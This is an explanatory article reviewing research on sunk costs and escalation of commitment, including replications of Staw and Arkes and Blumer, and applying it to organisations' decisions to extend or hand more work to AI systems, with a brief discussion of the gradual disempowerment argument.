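# Escalation of commitment, sunk costs and growing reliance on AI systems

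## What are sunk costs and escalation of commitment?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back. Economists hold that sunk costs should not influence later decisions, but psychologists have found that they often do. Escalation of commitment is a related pattern in which a person or organisation keeps putting resources into a course of action after evidence that it is going badly. The management scholar Barry Staw published the first demonstration in 1976, and researchers have since looked for the pattern in settings including bank lending, staff appraisals and professional basketball.

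Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) also incur sunk costs when they buy systems, connect them to older software, retrain staff and rearrange jobs. Later they have to decide how much more work to give the system. Each such choice is a handover, meaning a decision to let an AI system do a task, or make a decision, that people did before. The earlier spending may make the next handover look better justified than it is. Many firms could now face this problem. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Firms expected the 18% to reach 22% within six months.

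### The forward-looking rule

The standard rule is to base decisions only on future costs and benefits. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates this with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest, and the other paid twelve dollars for hers. On the day of the game, a blizzard begins. The contest winner decides that sitting in the snow would be worse than missing the game, but his friend wants to go to avoid wasting the twelve dollars. She has spent that money whether or not she goes, and she faces the same cold and the same game as he does. If they have the same tastes and the game isn't worth the misery to him, it isn't worth it to her either.

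An office with an AI system can apply the same rule. Suppose it has spent $60,000 setting up a system that drafts replies to customers. Running it for another year will cost $20,000 and save $30,000 of staff time, for a net gain of $10,000. A new rival product would cost $15,000 for the year, including the cost of switching, and save $40,000, for a net gain of $25,000. The office should switch because the rival's net gain is $15,000 higher, and subtracting the $60,000 from both options doesn't change that difference.

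Refunds and future costs should still affect the office's decision. If the first vendor would refund $20,000 on cancellation, that part of the money was never sunk, and it is a further reason to leave. If switching would instead require $20,000 of retraining, the rival's net gain would drop to $5,000, and the office should keep its current system because of that future cost, not because of what it has already spent. The cost of going back to human work, such as rehiring, also counts as a future cost.

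### How the sunk-cost effect differs from escalation

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of the money, time or effort one has already spent on it. This definition, from Arkes and Blumer, is wider than the one the economist Richard Thaler gave in 1980, which covered only the tendency to use a good or service more because one has paid for it. Under either definition, the effect requires only past spending. For example, someone with tickets to two shows on the same evening displays the effect if they go to the more expensive one while expecting to enjoy the other more, even if neither has had a bad review.

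Escalation also requires bad news. According to the psychologist Joel Brockner, people in an escalation situation have invested resources to reach a goal, have learned that they have not reached it, and cannot be sure that investing more would get them there. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, describe this more briefly as sunk costs, negative feedback, and a decision between proceeding and withdrawing. An office that extends a system that works well is therefore not escalating, however much it has spent. It could still be showing a sunk-cost effect if past spending tipped the decision.

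Researchers disagree about whether escalation is a mistake by definition. In their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases in which objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise. They accept that putting more into a struggling venture is often the best course. Their definition works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter can make one option plainly worse, but less well in a company whose AI system gets most replies right and some badly wrong, because nobody there knows for certain what another six months of work would achieve. A looser definition, continuing or increasing investment after evidence that things are going badly, is easier to apply to AI. An observer can establish that an organisation continued after poor results, and then ask separately whether it had good reasons.

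Escalation alone does not show that sunk costs were the cause. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, treat the sunk-cost effect as one of several drivers of escalation. Kelly and Milkman list other influences, including personal responsibility for the original choice and closeness to completion. A manager who expands a disappointing AI system may be influenced by the money already spent, or by having recommended the system to the board.

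### What organisations spend on adapting to AI

Adaptation spending is the money and effort spent fitting work to AI. The licence is the most visible part, and firms seem to foresee the rest poorly. According to the OECD's *The adoption of artificial intelligence in firms*, public institutions that help businesses adopt digital technology describe poorly prepared data as a fundamental barrier and report that managers underestimate how much AI will change the whole enterprise. Firms therefore probably do much of this spending after they have decided to buy.

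| Kind of spending | Can the organisation get it back? | What may remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and subscriptions | Partly, if the contract allows a refund or early exit | Nothing after the term ends |
| Integration with existing software | No | Connections that a rival product could also use |
| Data preparation | No | Clean records, useful with another system or with none |
| Retraining | No | Skills, for as long as the staff stay |
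| Redesigned jobs and procedures | No | Any improvement that does not depend on the AI system |
| Time spent learning to instruct the system | No | Habits that carry over to similar systems |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. An organisation recovers a cost when it gets money back. The cost of data preparation is sunk because nobody refunds the hours, but the clean records may continue to produce benefits. Under the forward-looking rule, those benefits count in full, but the expense of preparing the records is not a reason to use them.

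Even the licence fee may be harder to recover than it looks. According to the law firm William Fry's *Tech Report Return on Investment* (2026), many enterprise AI agreements of the past three years moved risk to the buyer without defining the expected return. The firm has an interest in persuading clients to review their contracts, and its description is general, with no count of agreements to support it. Still, a buyer whose contract promises no particular result will struggle to claim a refund when the results are poor.

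Most research on sunk costs concerns money, but people also invest time in learning to instruct AI systems. Today's office systems are often large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks in language, and people can spend weeks learning how to word requests to them. Until recently, the evidence was mixed on whether this kind of effort affects later decisions as money does. One early study found that people stuck with a product they had worked harder to choose, but a series of direct replications failed to find the effect.

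Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, obtained a clearer result. They asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to decide whether to do demanding mental arithmetic for "projects" with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of paying out. Some projects required a second problem before they could pay. Participants were more willing to take on a problem when they had already solved one for the same project. When the second problem was hard, they were more likely to continue if the first had been hard too. However, second-round choices came only from projects that participants had already agreed to work on, so they may overstate general willingness. The effort also lasted only seconds, so the study doesn't show how weeks of practice with an AI system would affect such decisions.

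### Keeping a system, spending more on it, and giving it a new task

People discussing an AI system tend to treat three separate decisions as one. The office whose system drafts replies to customers, for example, can decide whether to keep using it for drafting, whether to pay for more development to reduce its errors, and whether to let it also settle refund claims, which a member of staff settles now. The third would be a handover of work from staff to the system, and agreeing to either of the others does not imply agreeing to it.

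Research on sunk costs deals mostly with decisions to keep using something or to spend more on it. Roth and colleagues gathered 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect from work published between 1976 and 2013 and sorted them by two types of decision. In a *utilization* decision, the person has paid in full and can benefit without paying again, so the only question is whether, or how much, to use the thing. In a *progress* decision, the benefits arrive only if the project is completed, and stopping forfeits everything put in so far. They found a sunk-cost effect overall, but its size depended on the type of decision, which is a reason to be cautious about applying either result to another kind of decision.

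A decision to hand the system a new task fits neither type well. An office that decides not to let the system settle refunds loses nothing, since the system goes on drafting replies as before. Bogdanov and colleagues expected sunk costs to show up more readily in progress decisions because walking away from those means a total loss. By that reasoning, the pull toward giving the system a new task should be weaker. However, an office that pays a flat fee may regard an underused system as waste, and giving it another task then feels like getting the money's worth. That is close to a utilization decision, which is about how much to use something. But handing over a task also takes it away from a person, whereas a theatre subscriber who attends one more play changes only her own evening.

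Handovers also differ from renewals because somebody has to act to give a system a new task, whereas a subscription may renew itself. Feldman and Wong's work suggests that this difference could matter. In four experiments, they described a failing project to develop a device for hiding aircraft from radar. Some participants read that the project would end unless they acted to fund it, and others that it would continue unless they acted to stop it. Participants were more willing to continue when doing so required action. In the first experiment, their willingness averaged 57 on a 100-point scale, against 40 when continuing required no action. Across all four experiments, the difference was 0.37 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). Feldman and Wong argue that bad news makes people want to do something. If so, an office with a disappointing system might rather try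 a bolder use for it than wait, though a product-development scenario is only indirect evidence about AI.

Some practical guidance already treats handing work to AI as a separate decision. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires every delegation to be explicit and reversible, and requires teams to record what they have delegated and why. The stated reason is that organisations "ratchet delegation upward", which *HAIF* attributes to productivity pressure. It does not mention money already spent.

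### Why many small handovers could matter

One handover to AI in one office has little effect on anyone outside it, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a very large number of them could cause humanity to lose its influence over its own institutions. On their account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, both forms of influence weaken. The loss could come from "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues describe the possible end state as effectively irreversible, and warn that the usual means of correcting course might fail along the way. They do not claim that each step is irreversible, and they believe that people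 can still intervene.

Sunk costs play no part in their explanation. The economic forces they name are competition between firms, the ease of copying AI systems, slow regulation, and what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. A sunk-cost effect would be an additional force that would need a different remedy. Reasoning more carefully about past spending can solve the problem for a firm that hands over work to justify last year's budget, but not for one that does so because its rivals do.

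The weight this argument deserves depends on how easily people can reverse their reliance on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not meet that test. But a formal right to take a task back may not be enough to reverse reliance, because giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill to do it (Heydari, 2026, *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*).

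In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that speeds the process up. He expects conflict and organised resistance, and thinks the path could branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing economic power to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them. Jedlička's reversals would depend partly on organisations withdrawing from handovers that have gone badly, and neither side has measured how often this happens.

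## What did the main experiments find, and have they held up?

Much of the research on escalation and sunk costs grew out of two papers, Staw (1976) and Arkes and Blumer (1985). Both relied mainly on students who read about imaginary situations and said what they would do. Researchers have since repeated some of these experiments with more people, and economists have looked for the sunk-cost effect where participants had their own money or time at stake. Past spending often has a large effect on answers to written scenarios, but its effect on real choices has usually been smaller, and several experiments have found none.

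### Staw's experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, gave 240 business students a case about a company with falling earnings and two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Its directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into research and development (R&D) at one of the divisions. Half of the students chose the division themselves after studying ten years of sales and earnings. The others read that someone else had already chosen.

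The scenario then moved forward five years. Half of each group learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had lost even more money, and the other half learned the reverse. Everyone had $20 million to divide between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured how much of it went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

Students who had picked the division themselves gave it 64.8% of the new money, about $13.0 million, when it had done badly, but only 46.0%, or $9.2 million, when it had done well. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, who obtained the original case materials from Staw, report these figures in *Escalation Bias* (1993). Bad results had a weaker effect among students who had not made the first choice. The division received the most money when it had done badly and the student was responsible for having picked it.

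Armstrong and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show that anyone decided wrongly. The right split depends on what each division would earn from the next $20 million, and the students had too little information to work that out. Five years of losses might mean a division is a poor investment, or that its research has not paid off yet. The influence of responsibility is harder to defend, because who made the first choice doesn't affect what the next $20 million will earn.

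Later work suggests that people can escalate their commitment to a decision they didn't make. Schoorman and Holahan (1996), in *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results each increased escalation, but neither was necessary for it. If that is right, a manager who inherits an AI system could still invest too much in it.

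### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Staw's effect has a poor record in direct replications. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where students were responsible for the earlier decision and it had turned out badly. They found no escalation. Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven versions of the half of the experiment in which students were responsible for the earlier decision, using 365 students. They kept Staw's sales and profit figures but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design, and in three versions they labelled the periods as quarters instead of years.

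| Experiment | People | Share given to the first choice after bad results | Share after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw, R&D | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Singer and Singer, R&D | 96 | 46% | Not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues, advertising, years (MBA students) | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, years (undergraduates) | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarters (undergraduates) | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
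| Advertising, years (New Zealand undergraduates) | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, quarters (New Zealand undergraduates) | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design, years (New Zealand undergraduates) | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarters (New Zealand undergraduates) | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Averaged across the seven versions, students gave their first choice 54.1% of the money after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. They gave more after bad results in only two versions, and neither difference was statistically significant. Several groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected in any one of them, but the averages show no sign of the 19-point gap that Staw found.

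The change of subject might explain part of this. People expect research to take years to pay off, so they have more reason to be patient with it than with advertising. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, avoided that problem by using a Polish translation of Staw's own text. They ran all four conditions, and their final sample of 365 adults was about 50% larger than Staw's. Participants gave more money to the division that had done well. Responsibility for the original choice made no detectable difference, either alone or combined with bad results.

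Staw's responsible students briefly wrote down their reasons for the first choice, a step that Białek and colleagues left out. Writing the reasons down may have strengthened the students' attachment to that choice, but Armstrong's students also wrote down their reasons and did not escalate. The Polish participants did not simply pick the midpoint to finish quickly, since only 11% of them split the money evenly.

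Two more recent studies had less clear results. In *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two experiments on what happens when responsibility for a decision passes to someone else. A public atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed because the first experiment gave no evidence that the pattern was stable over time. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. The researchers preregistered that replication, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data, which limits their freedom to select favourable results afterwards.

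Experiments with other materials have sometimes found escalation. Białek and colleagues mention one that found it in simulated management decisions, and another that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. So Staw's effect may be real under conditions that nobody has yet identified, but it is too unreliable to predict that a particular manager will put more into a failing AI system because they chose it.

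### The radar-blank plane and other scenarios

Arkes and Blumer varied how much had already been spent, which Staw had not done. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline that had invested $10 million in a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was faster and far more economical. Forty-one of the 48 said they would still spend the last 10% of the research money. Another 60 students read that the company had not started such a project, but that an employee had suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on one. The rival's plane was again already on the market, and only 10 of the 60 said they would spend the money.

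The gap between 85% and 17% is very large, but the stories differ in more than past spending. The first group could finish a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million, whereas the second group's $1 million would buy only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran the second story again with a budget of $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students said yes. But those students had to spend the full $10 million, so no group without a past investment was offered a $10 million plane for $1 million. Some of the students who chose to finish may have thought, reasonably, that a nearly complete plane was cheap to finish and might sell.

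In a simpler scenario, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, could get no refund for either, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer later told other students that they had won a choice between the two trips in a radio promotion. Although these students had spent nothing, they chose the $100 trip almost as often (44 of 86). Both groups may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality, despite being told that they would prefer the $50 trip, so the first result may not be due to sunk costs.

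The ski question also gave unstable results. When Arkes and Blumer put it to 181 students to test whether studying economics helps people ignore sunk costs, only about a third chose the $100 trip, compared with more than half the first time. Students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and who received the question from their economics professor, did not do detectably better than psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

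Past spending can also discourage people from buying something new. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than the owner's current one and costs about half as much to run. Of the students told the money had gone on trucks, 77% would take the offer, compared with only 53% of those told it had gone on a press. Some who refused said they already had a good, expensive press. An organisation that has just paid for one AI system might turn down a better rival for the same reason. Sunk costs would then keep the old system in place and slow the adoption of new AI.

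People also respond to other people's sunk costs. When Arkes and Blumer described the plane company in the third person, 37 of 58 students thought it should finish the plane, and 2 of 37 thought it should start one. The majority in favour of finishing was smaller than among students who imagined running the company themselves.

### Past spending and estimates of success

The most relevant result for AI handovers comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Arkes and Blumer gave the two plane stories to new groups and asked them to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average rating was 41 among the 76 people whose story said the company had already invested, and 34 among the 82 people whose story said it had not started.

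If past spending raises estimates of success, a manager can follow the forward-looking rule, leaving out the money already spent, and still overstate the future benefits. Suppose an office could extend its AI system for $37,000, and would save $100,000 if the extension worked and nothing if it failed. With a 41% chance of success, the expected saving is $41,000 and the extension looks worthwhile. With a 34% chance, the expected saving is $34,000 and it does not. This seven-point difference would not change the decision if the extension cost $20,000 or $60,000.

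This finding needs more support. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance. Arkes and Blumer collected the estimates with the original stories, in which one plane costs $10 million and the other $1 million. When they repeated the choice with equal budgets, they did not collect estimates, so some of the extra confidence may have been a sensible response to a better-funded product. They also could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic after deciding to continue.

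Moral judgements offer some indirect support. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) ran preregistered experiments in which people considered whether to continue a harmful and fruitless action. Participants were more willing to continue, and found the action more acceptable, when someone had already invested in it. A better chance of success does not explain the difference, because continuing could achieve nothing in these stories. However, the experiments measured moral acceptability rather than forecasts of how well something would work.

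### The theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer also ran one experiment with paying customers. They sold season tickets for the Ohio University theatre to the first 60 people who asked for one, randomly charging each person the normal $15 or giving them $2 or $7 off. They excluded six people who had bought their tickets as couples, then collected the ticket stubs of the remaining 54 after each performance.

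Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, while the groups with discounts of $2 and $7 used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, attendance fell in all three groups, to 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer reliable. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the effect had lasted about six months. If adaptation spending works the same way, its effect should be strongest soon after the money is spent and weaken within a year or so.

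The evidence for this is weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the first-half differences reached significance only because Arkes and Blumer tested for an effect in one direction. Their overall analysis detected only the general fall in attendance. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) also point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price can lead buyers to expect a better product. Full-price customers might have gone more often because they thought the plays were good.

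Later field experiments have mostly found no sunk cost effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues review studies in which people paid different prices for water purification products, mosquito nets and extra tutorials. Paying more did not increase their use of any of these. One study in Ecuador, however, found higher attendance at schools whose pupils had to pay for their uniforms.

### Experiments with real stakes

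*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports an experiment in which online workers counted letters in blocks of Latin text. Those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They could then swap it for free for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 62 (23%) kept it.

Some of them may have kept the worse ticket just because it was theirs. People tend to value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. To measure this, Ronayne and colleagues gave the worse ticket to another 197 people who had done no counting, and 7% of them refused to swap. A further 25 people were asked to choose between the two tickets, and all took the better one. Working for the ticket therefore raised the refusal rate by about 16 percentage points.

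This is the best evidence that past effort can lead people into a clear mistake. But it did so for only a minority, and swapping one ticket is much simpler than making a decision about a business system. People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were less likely to keep the worse ticket. Białek and colleagues found no link between that kind of test and escalation, but their participants had shown no escalation in the first place.

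Other experiments with real money have had weaker or opposite results. Friedman and colleagues (2007) found only limited evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Ronayne and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had not incurred the cost through their own actions. Białek and colleagues describe a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that gave the same people both hypothetical scenarios and a task with real investments. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios, but in the task a higher upfront cost led to less commitment.

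Much of the older literature overstates the problem if what people say about imaginary spending is a poor guide to what they do. Ronayne and colleagues found some connection between people's answers and their behavior. People who scored higher on a scale built from eight written scenarios were more likely to keep the worse lottery ticket. The correlation was 0.26, which is too weak to predict how any one person will behave.

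Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a much larger test online, with 1,806 people. Participants earned some money, then paid to enter a second game in which they counted zeros for a declining reward and could stop whenever they liked. The entry price was set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Everyone knew the three possible prices beforehand, so nobody could take a high price as a sign of a better game. People played for nearly 14 minutes on average, and those who paid $2.50 played 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid $0.50.

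That difference is 0.09 of a standard deviation and is borderline statistically significant, even in a one-sided test for longer play. The standard error implies a range from slightly below zero to about 2.3 minutes, so a large effect is unlikely in this setting. The price difference was not trivial, since it exceeded what participants could have expected to earn elsewhere in the same time. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had suspected that earlier field experiments failed because they relied on discounts, which buyers may see as gains. They therefore included a high price that would feel like a loss, but found no sign that raising the price from middle to high had a larger effect than raising it from low to middle.

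They then tested the idea on YouTube, with time as the investment. Across 11,328 videos, a browser extension made 410 users wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip an advertisement. With a ten-second wait, people spent 6.8 seconds longer on advertisements than with no wait, but they did not watch the videos for any longer. They were also 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video began. The wait was very short and viewers had not chosen it, so this is weak evidence about an organisation that has spent months on integration. The result does show that requiring an investment upfront can drive people away as well as keep them.

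### Is time easier to write off than money?

Much of what goes into adaptation is staff time. For years the standard view was that people find sunk time easier to ignore than sunk money. This view came from experiments that the marketing researcher Dilip Soman published in 2001. He argued that people are used to keeping accounts of money but not of time, which they can't store or replace.

In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Soman's experiments with 821 Americans. In one, participants chose whether to take on a project, with or without an earlier investment of money or time. On a scale where 0 means no association, Soman had found an effect of 0.32 for money and 0.02 for time. In the replication, the effect was 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time.

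Another experiment compared tickets that people had obtained by spending different amounts of either money or time. As Soman had found, people responded differently to money and time, though the gap shrank from 0.61 to 0.38. The two results are compatible if people react to having spent time but are less sensitive to how much they spent. An organisation might then feel committed to an AI system because its staff have spent time learning it, but not feel twice as committed after 200 hours as after 100.

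Soman also reported that teaching people to think about time in economic terms strengthened the effect of sunk time. Petrov and colleagues used a short reading passage instead of a class and saw no change. All of these choices were imaginary, so they don't show how people treat real hours. Participants in Ronayne's experiment did spend real time and effort counting letters, and some kept an inferior ticket as a result. So there is no good reason to assume that staff time is exempt from the sunk-cost effect.

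### What size of effect to expect

The overall effect in Roth and colleagues' meta-analysis averages over different types of decision, so it poorly predicts the effect in any single setting. The meta-analysis also predates the experiments by Ronayne and by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, as well as the preregistered replications.

We should still expect a large effect when choices are imaginary. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a question about how many purchases they would make in a situation with or without a sunk cost. The average was 10.64 purchases with the sunk cost and 14.88 without it. This difference is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, in the same direction as in earlier research. The gap was similar when the researchers asked the question again in a later wave.

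The estimate should be much lower for real choices. When people decide how long to continue with something they have paid for, an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation is plausible, and zero can't be ruled out. The effect could be larger when people have worked for one option and can then swap it for another, as with the lottery tickets, though about three-quarters of people still swapped those. Replications are too inconsistent to give a reliable figure for how much more managers put into a project because they chose it themselves.

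An average effect of this size would rarely keep a plainly failing AI project going, but it could change the outcome of a close decision, and organisations face many of those when deciding how far to extend a system. The estimate is least certain for handovers, since none of the experiments with real stakes involved a new task. Applying their results to handovers requires assuming that past spending also improves people's opinion of work the system has never done.

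## Why do people and organisations put more into a failing course?

A manager may keep paying for a disappointing AI system to defend the decision to buy it, win back a loss or avoid appearing wasteful. The project may also be almost finished, or the manager's next promotion may depend on it. Researchers have proposed each of these as a cause of escalation. The differences matter in practice because a new manager, for example, has no earlier decision to defend but may dislike waste as much as the old one did.

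### Defending an earlier choice

Self-justification means defending an earlier decision, to oneself or others, by acting as if it was right. Kelly and Milkman describe how this could produce escalation. Someone who thinks of herself as competent chooses a project that then fails. The failure conflicts with her view of herself, which causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. She can relieve it by deciding that the project will recover if she puts in more money, since a recovery would mean that her original choice was right.

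If this is the cause, people who made the original choice should persist more than people who inherited it. Staw reported this pattern, though later attempts to repeat his result have often failed. Where the pattern does appear, *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers the simpler explanation that people tend to choose what they like. Most people who chose a project favour it, while many who inherited it would have picked something else. In two experiments, people who had not made the choice but preferred it anyway invested about as much as those who had made it, so responsibility added nothing beyond preference. On this view, the manager persists because she still believes the system is good, not to protect her ego.

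*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) reports three experiments, played for real money, on whether responsibility for earlier bets makes people more likely to keep betting. Participants played a simplified form of poker against a computer. At each stage they could pay to reveal another card or quit and keep their remaining points. Either they or the computer had made the earlier bets. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each for a bonus of up to €7.80, and they were more likely to keep paying after their own bets. The next two experiments also measured whether people had favoured the earlier bet. Those who had were more likely to continue, but responsibility still had a separate effect.

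Responsibility made decisions worse overall in these games, but players who had neither made nor favoured the earlier bet were more likely to give up too early. Someone new to a project may therefore be biased towards stopping, which is a problem for studies that treat newcomers as the neutral standard.

Kelly and Milkman think that decision makers look for evidence that supports their choice, which could explain why people responsible for a failing course come to believe that more money will help. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, found no sign of this bias. They gave 204 students bad news about a company division, then let them read up to six of twelve expert reports, half in favour of investing more and half against. Students read about as many reports on one side as on the other, whether or not they had chosen the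 division.

The bias appeared when students judged what they had read. In another experiment, 164 students picked four reports out of eight and rated their quality. Those who had chosen the division gave ratings that favoured investing more, compared with the ratings of people who had no decision to make. They also gave the failing division €11.48 million of the €20 million available, while the other students gave it €8.66 million. The slanted ratings accounted for about a third of the link between responsibility and investment.

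Schultze and colleagues then checked whether the ratings were just excuses for a decision already made. They gave another 204 students a mix of well-argued and badly argued reports. Students invested less when the case for investing was weak, so they were paying attention to the reports, but those responsible for the first choice still invested more than the others. Students who choose a division also tend to prefer it, so these results fit both Schulz-Hardt's explanation and self-justification.

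Kelly and Milkman describe a similar pattern in a large public-sector organisation, where supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting a clerical worker later rated that worker too favourably. If managers judge AI systems in the same way, asking them to read critical reports as well as favourable ones won't be enough, because they may find the critical ones less convincing.

### Taking risks to escape a loss

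Prospect theory offers an explanation that doesn't involve the ego. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Losing another 20 therefore feels less bad to someone already down 100 than to someone who has lost nothing. A person already down may accept a poor bet for the chance to break even.

Suppose someone has lost 100 and can stake 20 more for a 16% chance of recovering all 120. The average return is 19.2, so the bet loses 0.8 on average, and under the forward-looking rule they should stop. In prospect theory, the pain of a loss is its size raised to a power below one, here 0.88, times a multiplier that makes losses count for more than gains. The multiplier applies equally to both options, so the table leaves it out.

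| Starting position | Choice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already lost 100 | Stop | −(100^0.88) | −57.5 |
| Already lost 100 | Stake 20 more | 84% × −(120^0.88) + 16% × 0 | −56.7 |
| No earlier loss | Refuse the bet | 0 | 0 |
| No earlier loss | Stake 20 | 84% × −(20^0.88) + 16% × 100^0.88 | −2.5 |

The person who has lost 100 takes the bet because its score of −56.7 is slightly better than the −57.5 for stopping. Someone with no earlier loss refuses the same bet because it scores −2.5, while refusing scores zero. The multiplier does matter for that person, and at its usual estimate of about 2.25, the bet's score falls to −17.2.

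This calculation explains only why people take mildly bad bets. The stake is worth paying if the chance of success is at least 16.7%, and the person who is down 100 will accept any chance above about 14.8%. At 10%, they would stop too. Arkes and Blumer point to a second part of prospect theory that would make people accept worse odds. People give extra weight to certain outcomes, and stopping makes the loss of 100 certain.

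The prediction also depends on the reference point. Someone who has accepted the loss of 100 and now counts from there faces the same choice as a newcomer, and refuses the gamble. So prospect theory predicts that a manager who inherits a failing system could still escalate if she sees the money already spent as something to win back, and that the manager who bought it could stop if he has written the money off.

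The evidence comes partly from gambling. Arkes and Blumer cite a finding that racetrack bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many people are behind. In the third poker experiment, players were more likely to continue when outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* also describes an earlier study with imaginary investments, in which wording mattered only when participants had little other information. Managers usually know a lot about their own projects, so a report's wording may influence them less than it influences laboratory participants.

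### Not wanting to seem wasteful

Arkes and Blumer used prospect theory to describe the sunk-cost effect, but they thought it didn't explain why a sure loss is so unpleasant. They argued that it is unpleasant because stopping means admitting that the earlier money was wasted.

In one experiment, 89 students imagined buying a ready-made dinner on sale for $3, then buying an identical one for $5 because a friend was coming over. The friend cancels after both dinners are cooked, and one has to be thrown away. Sixty-six students had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner, and only two would eat the $3 one. The students had no failing decision to defend and no gamble that might recover the money, so a dislike of waste is the most natural explanation for preferring the $5 dinner. But most students didn't care which one they ate, even though choosing the $5 dinner required no extra spending.

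The printing company example in the previous section is a better test. Some students turned down a bargain that would have made the owner's new press look like a waste, even though refusing would have cost the owner money.

Arkes and Blumer distinguished this from cognitive dissonance. In classic dissonance experiments, people who put effort into an unpleasant task came to like it more, but Arkes and Blumer doubted that investors grow fond of failing investments. Their own results make the distinction less clear, because people whose story included past spending took a more favourable view of the troubled project, rating the radar-blank plane's prospects more highly.

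People can also use waste as an argument even if it doesn't sway them. When the US Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, in 1981, Senator Denton said that ending a project after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer accept that the canal's supporters may have had other motives, but note that the senators chose this argument to persuade people. A manager asking for more money for an AI system could use the argument in the same way.

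### Being nearly finished

People may also persist because they are close to finishing. According to Kelly and Milkman, finishing can gradually replace the original aim, a process psychologists call goal substitution. For example, a company starts a project to make a profit, but near the end the people working on it mostly want to complete it, even if the money would now earn more elsewhere.

Closeness to completion is hard to separate from sunk costs because they usually rise together. In the radar-blank plane story, students could have been responding to the money spent, how close the project was to completion or the small remaining cost. A clean test would keep past spending and remaining cost the same and change only how complete the project seemed. Kelly and Milkman report evidence that closeness has an effect separate from sunk costs.

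Extending an AI system has no natural end point, so this cause may depend on how managers write their plans. If a plan covers twelve departments and ten already use the system, managers may see the last two as work left to finish, whereas without the plan they would see each as a separate decision.

### Managers with different interests

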